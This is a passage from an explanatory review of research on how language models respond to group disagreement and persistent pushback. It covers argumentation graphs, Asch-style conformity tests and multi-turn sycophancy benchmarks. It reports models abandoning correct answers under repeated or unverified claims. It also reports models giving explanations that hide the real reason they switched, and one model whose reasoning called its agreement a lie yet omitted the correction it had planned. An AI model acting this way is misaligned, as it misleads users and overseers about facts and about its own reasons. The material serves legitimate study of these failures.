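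The graph's main benefit is that people can see which argument decided the answer and dispute it. In one example, a user spotted a fallacy in an attacking argument and reduced its strength from 0.9 to 0.5, which corrected the verdict from "false" to "true". Freedman and colleagues prove that strengthening an argument in a claim's favour never lowers the claim's score. But this guarantee holds even when the user is wrong. In a public thread, a hostile user who could edit the strengths could get any verdict they liked.

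Later systems extend the method. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) lets people interact with the graphs and can build them from a document. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) trains the models that write and score the arguments, and adds an "uncertain" verdict. A model would need that verdict in the station thread before P5 replies.

In the largest recent comparison, *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to predict 2,186 outcomes in six collections of debates and discussions. The model was 74.4% accurate when asked directly and at most 65.7% accurate with Freedman and colleagues' method. The version tested started every claim at 0.5, which had also lowered accuracy in the earlier tests.

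Han and colleagues' own method has the model write an argument from the perspective of each person who spoke, then builds a graph from these arguments. It was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 71.8% for counting the arguments for and against the outcome. But the graph also used a first estimate from a separate model, which alone was right 77.0% of the time. Without that estimate, the graph scored 74.8%, so weighing the arguments beat counting them by about three points but hardly beat asking the model directly.

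| Method | Accuracy on the debate collections |
|---|---|
| Freedman and colleagues' method, neutral start | 65.7% |
| Counting speakers' arguments for and against | 71.8% |
| Asking the model directly | 74.4% |
| Han and colleagues' graph, neutral start | 74.8% |
| The separate model's estimate alone | 77.0% |
| Han and colleagues' graph with that estimate | 78.4% |

The formula did help. When Han and colleagues gave a language model the same graph, strengths and first estimate but let it decide the answer, it scored 75.1%. However, when confidence in the first estimate was already at least 80%, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33, so it helped mainly in doubtful cases. The outcomes being predicted also included which side won a debate and whether a reply changed someone's mind. These are outcomes of persuasion, so a method that predicts them well could still be poor at working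 out when a photograph was taken.

### Testimony and mistakes in the graph

The main objection to these graphs is that they discard evidence. In Dung's framework, P2 and P3 add nothing to P1's argument if they copied it, which is correct, but they would also add nothing if all three had checked independently. P4's claim to have been at the station counts the same as a guess, since both attack the same dates.

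A graph can keep some of this information if it treats testimony as an argument with its own premises. P4's argument would be that P4 was there, recognises the scene and has no reason to lie. Other people could attack any of these premises. The software should also record where each argument came from, so that it can distinguish a copy from a second witness. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a graph that stores the source of each component. To decide how much a second witness should add, the model still needs something like the likelihood ratios in Bayes' rule.

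Han and colleagues tested another way to take account of sources, this time for checking claims against web pages. Their system gives each piece of evidence a credibility score, and when two pieces contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. It had, according to a news headline, but according to the body of the same article, vomiting had caused the tear. The body scored 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the body attacked the headline, and the model changed its answer from a wrong "yes" to a correct "no".

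On a set of questions with conflicting sources, this system was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 78.2% for a model that only read the sources. Telling the model which pieces of evidence the graph accepted, without their credibility scores, reduced accuracy to 76.7%. So the graph was useful only with information about the sources, which supports the objection to graphs that omit it. For 73% of these questions, the graph accepted all the evidence, so it didn't separate good sources from bad ones.

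The other part of the objection is that the result depends on someone reading the thread correctly. The station thread shows that a single wrong arrow can change the result.

| How the software reads the thread | Grounded extension | What the model should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | The page and "2019" | 2019 |
| It takes P5's link for another bare claim of 2019 | Empty | Undecided among all three dates |
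| It misses that the page rules out 2021 | The page | Undecided between 2019 and 2021 |
| It takes P6's insult for an argument against 2019 | The page and the insult | None of the three dates |

The last mistake is the worst. Nobody bothers to argue against an insult, so it goes unanswered and defeats the only date the page had not ruled out.

Language models can help check the graphs, but they also raise false alarms. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) found that a model acting as reviewer caught nearly all structural defects, such as arguments that support each other in a circle. It also objected to almost one in ten correct graphs, and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical graphs. They recommend using ordinary software for whatever it can check exactly, and models and people for the rest. In this thread, software could check for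 circular support, but a model or person would have to recognise that P6 was only being rude.

In a public thread, the model can also check its reading of the arguments with the people who made them. If it posts a sentence saying, for example, that the archived page rules out both later dates, P4 can reply that the page shows a different flood. That reply would be a reason to look at the page again, while repeating "this week" would not.

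## Experiments in which a group gives the model a wrong answer

Researchers can test how a model treats a group's opinion by asking it a question it can answer, attributing the same wrong answer to all the other participants, and asking again. The method comes from experiments on people that Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. He seated one volunteer among seven to nine actors for what he called a vision test. Each person said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The right answer was obvious, but on some trials all the actors named the same wrong line before the volunteer answered.

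*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) recounts experiments in which actors gave a wrong answer and volunteers repeated it on about 32% of trials. The rate fell to about 5.5% when one actor gave the right answer. Adding actors beyond the first three or four had little effect, according to *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026).

The first versions of Asch's conformity experiment for language models used written questions instead of lines. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) compared unanimous groups with groups whose answers varied, and *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) tested wrong and right guidance separately. Both found that models often followed a majority. Models have changed so much since then that the rates in these papers are a poor guide to how often current models conform.

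### Choosing between two good words

Judging lines is easy for people but an odd task for a program that works with text. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) instead had six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fill in the blanks in ten sentences. One sentence needed an adjective for the view hikers hoped to find at a summit.

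Each model first filled each blank 100 times without suggestions. The words it used at least five times were its preferred words. A different model then supplied words that the tested model had never used: one close in meaning to its favourite, one partly similar and one very different. In the main test, the tested model chose among two of these words and two fillers that it almost never picked. It made this choice 100 times alone, then 100 times for each group size after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had picked the word it chose less often when alone. The conformity shift is the increase in how often it picked that word.

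When the participants picked another of the model's preferred words, the average shift was 22 percentage points with one participant and 49 with ten. When ten participants picked a word the model had never used, the average shift was 30 points if the word was close in meaning, 24 if partly similar and 0 if very different. Each of these averages changed by less than 3 points between five participants and ten. All six models conformed. When ten participants picked another preferred word, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

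Some questions produced much sharper changes. GPT-6 Sol never chose "spectacular" over "breathtaking" when alone, but chose it 9% of the time after one participant had and 99% of the time after two had. Larger groups sometimes had less influence. Two participants made the same model 64 percentage points more likely to call the destruction of a rainforest "indiscriminate" instead of "wanton", but ten made it only 29 points more likely. Another of the six models chose "deserted" over "empty" for a gallery 43% of the time when alone, but 2% after ten participants had chosen "deserted".

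Some of this conformity may be reasonable updating. Both words in a pair were often good English, and the prompt asked for the most appropriate one, which depends partly on what other people would say. A jump from 0% to 99% doesn't require a large change in credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.4 that "spectacular" is the better word, and always picks the word it thinks is more likely to be better. If each participant's choice of "spectacular" has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, two participants raise that credence to 0.6, and the model switches every time.

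A sensible model's shift might also flatten after five participants. If the participants' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five of them provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent answers, and ten provide about as much as 1.8. On some questions, though, the model was already following the group nearly every time with five participants, so its shift could hardly grow further.

The models' resistance to very different words is reassuring, because ten people who call the view "obstructed" are more likely to be joking or copying than right. If a model treated their answers as independent and gave each a likelihood ratio of 3, together they would favour that word by about 59,000 to 1. The models evidently didn't count answers that way. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could still lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps. Their experiment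 didn't test this, because every trial was a new conversation.

### The same answer without a speaker

When a prompt reports that several participants gave the same wrong answer, it also repeats that answer, so a model might be reacting to the repetition rather than to the participants. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) separated these two effects by removing the participants from the prompt and keeping the wrong answer.

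The researchers tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Each model answered up to 2,500 multiple-choice questions. The researchers then inserted six lines that all gave the same wrong option and asked again, leaving the model's first answer in view. They chose the wrong option to which the model had given the highest probability. In the version without a speaker, the lines read "The answer is B" or similar, under a heading that indicated only that the text had appeared before the final answer. Other versions attributed the same option to various sources.

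| What the model read before answering again | Share of right answers it abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six lines giving an option that didn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six neutral reminders, with no answer in them | 19.7% |
| Six numbered people giving the wrong option | 57.4% |
| Six lines giving the wrong option, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six named people giving it in a conversational tone | 66.8% |
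| A panel of expert professors giving it | 79.4% |
| A retrieved reference giving it | 80.4% |

Most of the apparent conformity remained when the wrong answers weren't attributed to a group. Attributing them to numbered people even had less effect than naming no speaker. Hu and Qu suggest that the models treated the inserted text as evidence and gave it more weight when it looked authoritative. In a separate test on two of the models, introducing the text as an unrelated random string cut the share of right answers they abandoned from 97% to 52%. That is still far too high, because a random string is no reason to change an answer.

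Part of the effect is instability. Even when the six lines without a speaker gave the same right answer as the model, it abandoned that answer 25.7% of the time. The difference between these lines and a simple request to double-check is also smaller outside multiple-choice questions. When Hu and Qu hid the options from two of the models, the models changed 75.4% of their right answers after lines without a speaker and about 49% after a request to double-check.

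It is unclear how far the result applies to larger models. Within the Qwen family, the share of right answers the models abandoned rose with size, from 62% at 1.5 billion parameters to 92% at 7 billion, but this trend did not hold across families. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, tested five models, including the newer Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model received one message from another model and source material from which it could work out the answer itself. The message led the models to abandon 11% of the answers they got right without it, and 32% in the worst combination of model and dataset.

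In 77 of the 82 cases that Gong and colleagues checked, the model's new answer matched the wrong answer in the message. Labeling the message as unverified tool output, or removing its source, made no measurable difference. So labels can have little effect on newer models too, although these models gave in much less often when they had their own evidence.

A model that has switched answers may give readers little sign of why. The models Hu and Qu tested gave their new wrong answers an average probability of 0.92. When the researchers asked for an explanation after a switch in the condition without a speaker, 95% of the replies offered reasons about the question itself, and 1.4% mentioned reconsidering. If a public chatbot behaved the same way, it could change its answer because a claim was repeated in a thread, then post an argument that looked like the real reason for the change.

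### Copies and separate speakers

Hu and Qu also compared a repeated line with the same number of named speakers, using two of their models.

| Lines giving the wrong answer | A different named speaker for each line | Same line repeated, no speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3% | 91.6% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| 3 | 68.6% | 81.4% |
| 6 | 62.7% | 74.7% |

The paper concludes that repeated text can sway a model about as much as a real majority, and that counting agreeing sources is therefore a poor test of independent agreement. The warning is right, but the comparison doesn't show that copies sway models more than separate witnesses do. The two columns already differ by 40 points with a single line, before any repetition, because only one column names a speaker. A better test would compare one named person saying the same thing six times with six named people each saying it once.

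The results down each column are more encouraging. Extra copies did not strengthen the effect of the first line and even weakened it, while a second speaker did strengthen it. This is roughly consistent with how Bayes' rule treats copies and independent replies. But the first line had far too much influence. In the flooded station thread, such a model might already have dropped 2019 after P1's reply, regardless of what P2 and P3 posted.

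Results on group size differ between experiments. Bellina and colleagues showed models images and asked them to match lines or colours, or to compare numbers of dots. Most of the models conformed more as the group grew to ten, and some eventually gave the wrong answer almost every time. In a few large models, conformity levelled off at three or four participants, as it does in people.

The models in those image tests also conformed more when the colours were harder to tell apart. This makes sense because a harder question gives more reason to rely on others. However, a model's confidence in the right answer had no consistent effect on whether it followed the group.

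### Right groups and wrong groups

A group can also be right when the model is wrong. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured both harmful and beneficial revision in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. After giving its first answer, each model read short statements such as "I would go with (C)" from six named, simulated people, then answered again.

When all six people agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, compared with 15.6% when the six disagreed. When all six agreed on the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7% when the six disagreed. Agreement raised the rate of harmful changes by 47 percentage points and the rate of helpful ones by only 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

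Much of that gap comes from the baseline. In the group that disagreed, three people gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer had the most support. This baseline would itself reduce harmful revision and increase beneficial revision. Hu and Qu drew on the same pool of questions but used a plain request to double-check as their baseline, and their models were about as easy to correct as to mislead. With six numbered people, the models abandoned 57.4% of right answers when the group was wrong and corrected 55.5% of wrong answers when it was right. With the expert panel, the figures were 79.4% and 78.4%.

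Even when a model abandons right answers and corrects wrong ones at equal rates, group pushback can do more harm than good, because an accurate model has more right answers to lose. Suppose a model starts with 70 right answers out of 100. At the rates for numbered people, a group that was always wrong would make it abandon about 40 of them, while a group that was always right would lead it to correct about 17 of its 30 mistakes.

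Asking the models to reason step by step cut harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5% when the group unanimously gave a wrong answer, but it also cut beneficial revision from 52.7% to 32.5% when the group unanimously gave the right one. Qu and colleagues suggest that the model's own reasoning, which stays in the conversation, makes it stick to its first answer, right or wrong. Asking the models to reflect on the whole conversation before giving a final answer also reduced both kinds of revision.

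### Who the participants are said to be

Soffer and colleagues tested whether a model follows a group more readily when the prompt says the model belongs to that group. They tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using questions that each model had already answered correctly. They asked each question again in a new conversation, after seven participants had given the same wrong answer. The prompt put the participants in the model's own group, another group or no group. The figures for people come from a 1990 version of Asch's experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues.

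| Who gave the wrong answers | No group named | Own group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the 1990 experiment | 32% | 58% | 8% |
| Models, average of the three divisions below | 13.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Models divided into Blue and Green | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Models divided into AI and human | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Models divided by model family | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Models shifted in the same direction as people, but less. The effect of the colours is the clearest sign of bias, because the prompt assigned them without explanation and they carry no information about who is right. A group labelled as human had about as much influence as an unlabelled group. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models may assume unlabelled participants are human, or that training to take people's input seriously may keep models from giving human answers less weight, as they otherwise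 would.

Adding a participant who gave the right answer didn't help the models resist the majority, though it had helped people in Asch's experiments. When the dissenter belonged to the same group as the majority, the models followed the majority about as often as they did without a dissenter. When the majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter from the other group, the models followed the wrong majority 21.4% of the time, up from 16.7%. Letting the models reason before answering halved conformity to unlabelled groups, to 6.7%, and removed most of the differences between groups.

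Labels that claim expertise are harder to judge because, if true, they would be evidence. When the prompt described the participants as safety-aligned, the models followed them 19.6% of the time, compared with 6.2% when it described them as not safety-aligned. In Hu and Qu's experiment, putting the word "Expert" in front of each line added only about 2 points on questions where the model's confidence was below 90%, while introducing a panel of professors added about 9 more. Nobody had verified any of these descriptions, and people in a public thread can write anything in their profiles.

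Qu and colleagues report that models moved further towards an answer when more of its supporters had titles such as "team leader". The increase from one title to five was about 30 points when the answer was right and 28 when it was wrong. But everyone without a title gave the opposite answer, so each extra title also added a vote, and it is unclear how much of the increase came from the titles. Giving one person a title in the group with three right and three different wrong answers left the votes unchanged, and raised harmful revision only from 15.6% to 20.6%.

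Most of the models that Bellina and colleagues tested conformed more when the prompt said that their answers would be public. These tasks had clear right answers, so the result casts some doubt on the earlier suggestion that an audience matters mainly on questions without a factual answer. Shapira and colleagues found almost no such effect on factual questions, but they varied whether a single user, rather than a group, would see the answer.

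### Groups that disagree

In only a few experiments do participants contradict one another, and these come closest to a real thread with conflicting corrections. The simplest case is an even split between the right answer and one wrong answer. If the participants are equally reliable, their answers cancel out, and a model should change its answer no more often than when someone asks it to double-check.

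In Bellina and colleagues' colour-matching task, Qwen2.5 32B followed the wrong answer almost every time when a large group was unanimous. This effect almost disappeared when half of the participants gave the right answer, and it was markedly weaker even when only 20% did.

Results were much worse in Hu and Qu's even split, in which three lines stated the right answer and three stated the same wrong one. The models abandoned 44.3% of their right answers when the lines had no speaker, 36.5% when they came from numbered people, 45.1% from named people and 39.6% from experts. After a request to double-check, they abandoned only 10.3%. The split also led them to correct between 16.2% and 40.0% of their wrong answers, depending on how the lines were attributed.

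Models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table shows the share of right answers that each model abandoned. The first two columns differ only in the split, but the last comes from Qu and colleagues, who attributed the answers to named people.

| Model | Six lines with the same wrong answer | Three right and three with the same wrong answer | Three right and three with different wrong answers |
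|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6% | 66.1% | 17.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.1% | 63.5% | 51.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.0% | 57.9% | 10.5% |

Qwen2.5-7B kept far more of its right answers when the group was evenly split than when it was unanimously wrong, which fits the larger Qwen model's result on colours. An even split hardly helped Llama or Mistral, and Gemma abandoned more right answers when the lines contradicted each other than when they were all wrong. Hu and Qu's aggregate figures use a single order of the lines, so a tendency to follow the first or last line may explain part of these results.

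All four models did better when the wrong answers differed from one another, as they should have, because the right answer then had three supporters and each wrong answer had one. If each person's answer has a likelihood ratio of 3, the group's answers favour the right answer by 9 to 1 over any wrong answer that someone gave. Yet the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers and corrected only 32.7% of their wrong ones. When they abandoned a right answer, they switched about one time in six to an option that nobody in the group had chosen.

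Qu and colleagues also varied how many of the six people gave an answer. Those who did were split evenly between right and wrong, and the rest said they were unsure. The models changed 34.9% of their answers when all six people gave one, and still changed 25.3% when all six were unsure. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell by an average of 2.93 points when all six were unsure, but by only 0.33 when all six gave an answer. Uncertainty in the group may be a sign that a question is hard, but so is disagreement.

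Experiments conflict on whether a single dissenter helps a model resist a wrong majority. On visual tasks, a small minority of right answers helped, but Soffer and colleagues found little benefit from one right answer among seven. They also cite an experiment published in 2025 by Xuan Liu and colleagues, in which one right answer made most models conform more. These experiments used different types of question and different models, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

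None of these tests with numerical results matches the station thread before P5 replies. There, everyone who gives a date rejects the model's answer, but they disagree about what should replace it. In the even splits, half of the group supports the right answer. The early experiment in *Conformity in Large Language Models* is closer. In it, a participant who gave a different wrong answer from the others reduced conformity. Shapira and colleagues also tested a case where a user and an outside source backed different wrong options, but that conflict is not within a group.

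These tests also made the models pick an answer. In the station thread, the best response to P1 and P4 may be that the date is uncertain. A multiple-choice test without that option counts a model as conforming or resisting when it might have done neither.

### Simulated participants and real users

In all of these experiments, the participants were simulated, using text supplied by researchers or other models. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models with several named users at once, but those users were also simulated, and they disagreed about instructions rather than facts. The prompt gave each user a level of authority, which helped determine whose request the model should follow, whereas people who disagree about a photograph have no such ranking.

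Apparently no published experiment has had several people dispute a model's factual answer at the same time. Existing results may apply only partly to this situation, because scripted participants usually answer the original question without responding to the model. In the experiments by Soffer and colleagues and by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, the model hadn't yet given an answer in that conversation when the participants gave theirs. The two-step tests by Hu and Qu and by Qu and colleagues are closer to a public thread, because the model's first answer stays in view when the others speak.

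People in threads also give reasons, while most simulated participants only name an option. Gong and colleagues found that reasons matter. When they rewrote a message so that its argument led to the opposite conclusion, accuracy moved in the expected direction in all 11 combinations of model and dataset they tested. When they changed only the stated conclusion, the effect was statistically significant in four of nine.

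Finally, none of these experiments let the participants react to the model's revised answer. If a model in the station thread changed its answer to "this week", P4 could object again, and P1 might push harder after seeing the change.

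## Experiments in which one person keeps pushing back

Most of the simulated participants in the group experiments gave only one answer, whereas a real person who disagrees with a chatbot often keeps objecting. To test the effect of repeated objections, researchers ask a model a question, record its first answer, then send a series of objections and check after each one whether the answer has changed. They either write the objections in advance, so that every model receives the same wording, or have another model play the user and respond to each reply.

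In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used fixed objections. They asked eight models 200 questions with step-by-step reasoning switched off, then pushed one answer, X, three times. The first push began "I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X". If a question had a right answer, X was always wrong. In 12 further versions of each conversation, the user put an extra sentence before the same pushes, such as a claim to expertise or "I feel hopeless about this". The researchers counted a model as adopting X if it didn't back X at first but did in its last reply.

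Plain repetition led the model to adopt the user's position in 15.0% of conversations. The average rate was slightly lower when the user added a fallacy (12.9%) or an emotion (13.2%). Rates varied more between individual sentences. The rate fell to 9.1% when the user told the model that it must either agree or not care about the user, and rose to 17.4% when the user claimed that everyone else agreed.

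The kind of question mattered far more than the wording. Models adopted X in 1.3% of conversations about facts they could check in one step, 13.1% about contested policies, 29.7% about hard logic puzzles and 77.0% about personal choices, such as whether to take a bath or a walk. More than half of all adoptions concerned personal choices, which have no wrong answer, so the 15.0% figure is a poor guide to how often a user can talk a model out of a fact.

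Some models also change an answer when a user just repeats the question. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a control for this, in which researchers replay the conversation up to the model's answer, then repeat the question with or without a line of pressure. The effect of the pressure is the difference between how often the model changes its answer in the two cases. Yang and colleagues ran no version without pushback, so their rates may include some answers that the models would have changed anyway.

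### Giving up an answer and not having one

The logic puzzles help explain why models yield. Yang and colleagues measured how hard X was to check by the smallest number of clues that would rule it out. Models adopted X 6.4% of the time when one clue was enough, and 48.0% of the time when they had to combine 12 or 16.

The researchers then counted a puzzle as solvable for a model if at least 80% of its first answers in the other 12 versions of the same conversation were right, and as unsolvable if at most 20% were. Adopting X on a solvable puzzle is a flip, and adopting it on an unsolvable one is deference. On the hard puzzles, models flipped in 3.5% of conversations and deferred in 35.5%.

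Stating the right answer first did little to stop models from adopting X. When a model correctly answered a puzzle it usually got wrong, it still adopted X 38.6% of the time, compared with 34.7% when its first answer was wrong. Deutsch and Gerard's students rarely abandoned a judgment they had signed, but giving an answer did not have the same effect on models on these puzzles.

Deferring to someone who sounds sure can be reasonable when the model can't solve the puzzle itself, because that person's confidence is some evidence. Deferring looked bad in this experiment because the person's answer, X, was always wrong by design. The model's clearer mistake was presenting X as the answer instead of admitting uncertainty.

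With reasoning at its maximum, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 98.1% of the hard puzzles, up from 24.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved all of them. At that setting, neither model adopted X in any conversation about a puzzle or a set of equations.

*The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found, by contrast, that ten models gave in more readily on clear multiple-choice medical questions than on ambiguous diagnostic cases. The format may explain this difference. The ambiguous cases were open-ended, and switching to another listed option may be easier than replacing a diagnosis the model wrote itself.

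### Whether longer conversations wear models down

Yang and colleagues found that 84.0% of final adoptions began with the model's reply to the first push, 9.3% with its reply to the second, and 6.6% with its reply to the third. Personal choices raise the first figure, because models nearly always gave in on those at once. Based on the published counts, about two thirds of the other adoptions began at the first push.

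*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 play a sincere but mistaken user for up to 25 turns, including the opening question. The questions contained false assumptions, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The user wrote one sentence at a time, never conceded, and had to add a new argument, example or detail each turn. The conversation ended if the model being tested asserted the false assumption as a general truth, which the researchers call a collapse. GPT-5.6 Terra's collapse rate rose from 25% by turn 5 to 65% by turn 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 51% to 97%.

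These rates include a few questions that the models got wrong before any objection. They also could only rise, because a collapse ended the conversation before the model could recover. A better test of whether models wear down is how often they collapse at each stage if they haven't already. The table shows this rate for the four commercial models, calculated from the published rates and excluding questions they got wrong at first.

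| Turns | Conversations still going | Share that ended in collapse | Approximate chance per objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 381 | 39% | 12% |
| 6 to 10 | 232 | 47% | 12% |
| 11 to 15 | 124 | 23% | 5% |
| 16 to 20 | 96 | 14% | 3% |
| 21 to 25 | 83 | 13% | 3% |

The average objection's chance of success stayed level for about nine objections and then fell, probably because the answers that were easiest to overturn had already changed. Persistence still increased the overall chance of overturning an answer, since even a 3% chance per objection adds up over many attempts.

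The two studies also measure different things. Yang and colleagues looked at the last reply, so a model could concede and then recover. In 42% of the conversations in which GPT-5.6-Luna had conceded, it no longer backed X at the end. But when models withdrew a concession on a question with a right answer, they returned to that answer only 23% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 5 ended up adopting only 0.5% of the wrong answers that Yang and colleagues pushed on easily checked facts, but its collapse rate in SPINE was 42% after five turns. Differences between the questions may explain part of this gap, and the simulated user's ability to adapt explains another part. DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate after five turns was 50% with the adaptive user, but 20% when Tang and colleagues gave it fixed objections instead. When a user repeats a claim three times, the model mostly gives in at once or not at all,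 while a user who keeps inventing arguments may eventually find one that works. The results on timing are therefore compatible.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used a more ordinary simulated user who sent five messages. Eight recent models gave in to pressure without new grounds in 33% of the conversations that tested for sycophancy. The researchers say that sycophancy builds over turns, because 94% of the failures they identified came after the first reply. But that figure doesn't show that failures came late. If failures were spread evenly over the five replies, 80% would come after the first, and even a model that conceded to the first objection would be counted in that group.

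The studies seem to conflict over emotion. Tang and colleagues found that a model's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional appeals but only 21.6% of plain disagreements. However, they counted partial concessions as weakening, and their simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so it may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering. The appeals also differed. A user in SPINE could say that the correction made them feel stupid, which gives a model more reason to soften its reply than a general statement of hopelessness does.

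Tang and colleagues also read the reasoning that models produced as they gave in to the user. The correct position still appeared there in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. They take this as a sign that models yield to please the user. However, the model had usually stated that position earlier in the conversation and may only have been recalling it, which weakens this evidence. In a more telling case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreeing about the traffic lights as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the model left the correction out of its reply.

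### When the person pushing back may be right

A test in which the user is always wrong rewards a model for never changing its mind. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, avoided this with a benchmark called DuET-PD. If a model's first answer was right, they argued for a wrong one over three turns, and if it was wrong, they argued for the right one.

GPT-4o, a leading model when it came out in 2024, answered 55.85% of the general knowledge and reasoning questions correctly. After three misleading messages, its accuracy fell to 27.32%, so it kept about half of its right answers. It also accepted 85.32% of the valid corrections. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 98.74% of them, but it also gave up 96.65% of its right answers.

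In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 308 medical questions. After it answered, a physician told it that it was wrong and named another option. When that option was right, the physician gave the explanation from the question set, and when it was wrong, the physician gave a plausible explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to invent beforehand.

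| What the physician offered besides an answer | Right answers GPT-4o abandoned | Wrong answers it corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Professional authority | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| An explanation | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Both | 38.7% | 97.8% |

GPT-4o rarely changed its answer when physicians challenged it without giving a reason, even when the answer was wrong. When they gave an explanation, it accepted nearly every valid correction but also many mistaken ones. It had answered 216 questions correctly, so if physicians had challenged every answer with an explanation, it would have lost about 67 right answers and gained about 86. By the formula from Lee's experiment, the same rates would reduce the accuracy of any model that started above about 75%.

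The physician's claimed record also affected GPT-4o. When the prompt said that the physician had been right in all nine previous cases and the model wrong in all nine, GPT-4o corrected 59.1% of its wrong answers and abandoned 12.0% of its right ones. When the prompt reversed the records, it corrected 3.4% of its wrong answers and abandoned 0.6% of its right ones. Giving weight to a good record is sensible, but the model had no way to check this one from the prompt. It had less reason to follow wrong answers from American physicians more often than those from Cameroonian physicians (10.9% versus 8.4%).

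Pulipaka and colleagues also tested openness to evidence, and all eight of their models updated every time the user gave good grounds. They conclude that these scenarios mainly confirm that their scoring doesn't count justified changes of mind as sycophancy. The perfect result is therefore little evidence of whether models would accept a correct but poorly supported objection.

### Claiming that other people agree

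A persistent user can also say that others share their view. Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o that either one physician or three unanimous physicians disagreed with its correct diagnosis and preferred a particular wrong one. GPT-4o abandoned 1.4% of its correct answers when told of one physician and 22.0% when told of three. When the message said the physicians disagreed but didn't name an alternative, Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 2.8% for one physician and 39.8% for three.

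If the three physicians were real and independent, the models arguably changed their answers too rarely. If each physician is right 70% of the time and their errors are spread evenly over the other four options, three matching answers favour that option over the model's by about 800 to 1. But the models had only a message saying that the physicians agreed, and whoever wrote it could have invented the physicians.

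Even a small chance that the person invented such a claim weakens it as evidence, just as a small chance that repliers coordinated weakens unanimous replies. Suppose P1 in the flooded station thread says that three friends independently dated the photograph to this week. Assume the friends are as reliable as the other repliers, but there is a 10% chance that P1 would have made the claim whatever the truth. The claim then favours this week over 2019 by only about 2.7 to 1, slightly less than one ordinary reply would.

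Models don't always yield more often when a message claims that more sources agree. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a message with three anonymous perspectives was most persuasive when it ended by saying that "3 out of 3 sources" agreed. The tested model yielded to that version 82% of the time, compared with 65% when the message said "100 out of 100 sources". It yielded only 30% of the time to a statement that three models agreed, without the three perspectives. A claimed consensus may therefore work better when it matches what the model can see in the message.

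A claim of consensus can also have a longer-lasting effect than plain disagreement. Zhu and colleagues repeated the same message to GPT-4o for ten rounds after a correct answer. Plain disagreement made it change 22.7% of its answers at some point, but only 13.4% were wrong in the last round. A claim that other physicians all agreed changed fewer answers, 15.7%, but 13.9% were wrong in the last round. In both cases the first change came around the fifth round on average, so repeating the same message can change an answer even when the first few attempts don't.

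No ranking of tactics holds across all these studies. Of the 13 versions Yang and colleagues tested, the claim that everyone agreed had the highest adoption rate, but its lead over plain repetition was small and could be due to chance. In SPINE, "everybody knows" was the least effective tactic on false assumptions. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions about images and found that simply stating a wrong answer worked best overall. Claimed authority worked better than claimed consensus when the pressure came with the question, but consensus worked better once the model had answered, by about 41% to 35%. That order held for only three of the five models.

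Small models can respond in opposite ways to the same kinds of pushback. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) compared one Qwen and one Llama model. "Are you sure?" overturned more of Qwen's right answers than an emotional appeal did, but the reverse was true for Llama. If one model resists a certain kind of wording, developers can't assume that another will.

### One persistent person in a public thread

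These experiments apply most directly when the software shows a model only one branch of a thread, so that each objector argues with it almost privately and, as with the airport video, gets a separate attempt. If 50 people each had an independent 1.3% chance of getting the model to back down on a simple fact, there would be a 48% chance that at least one succeeded. The actual chances would depend heavily on the fact, since models back down on some far more often than on others.

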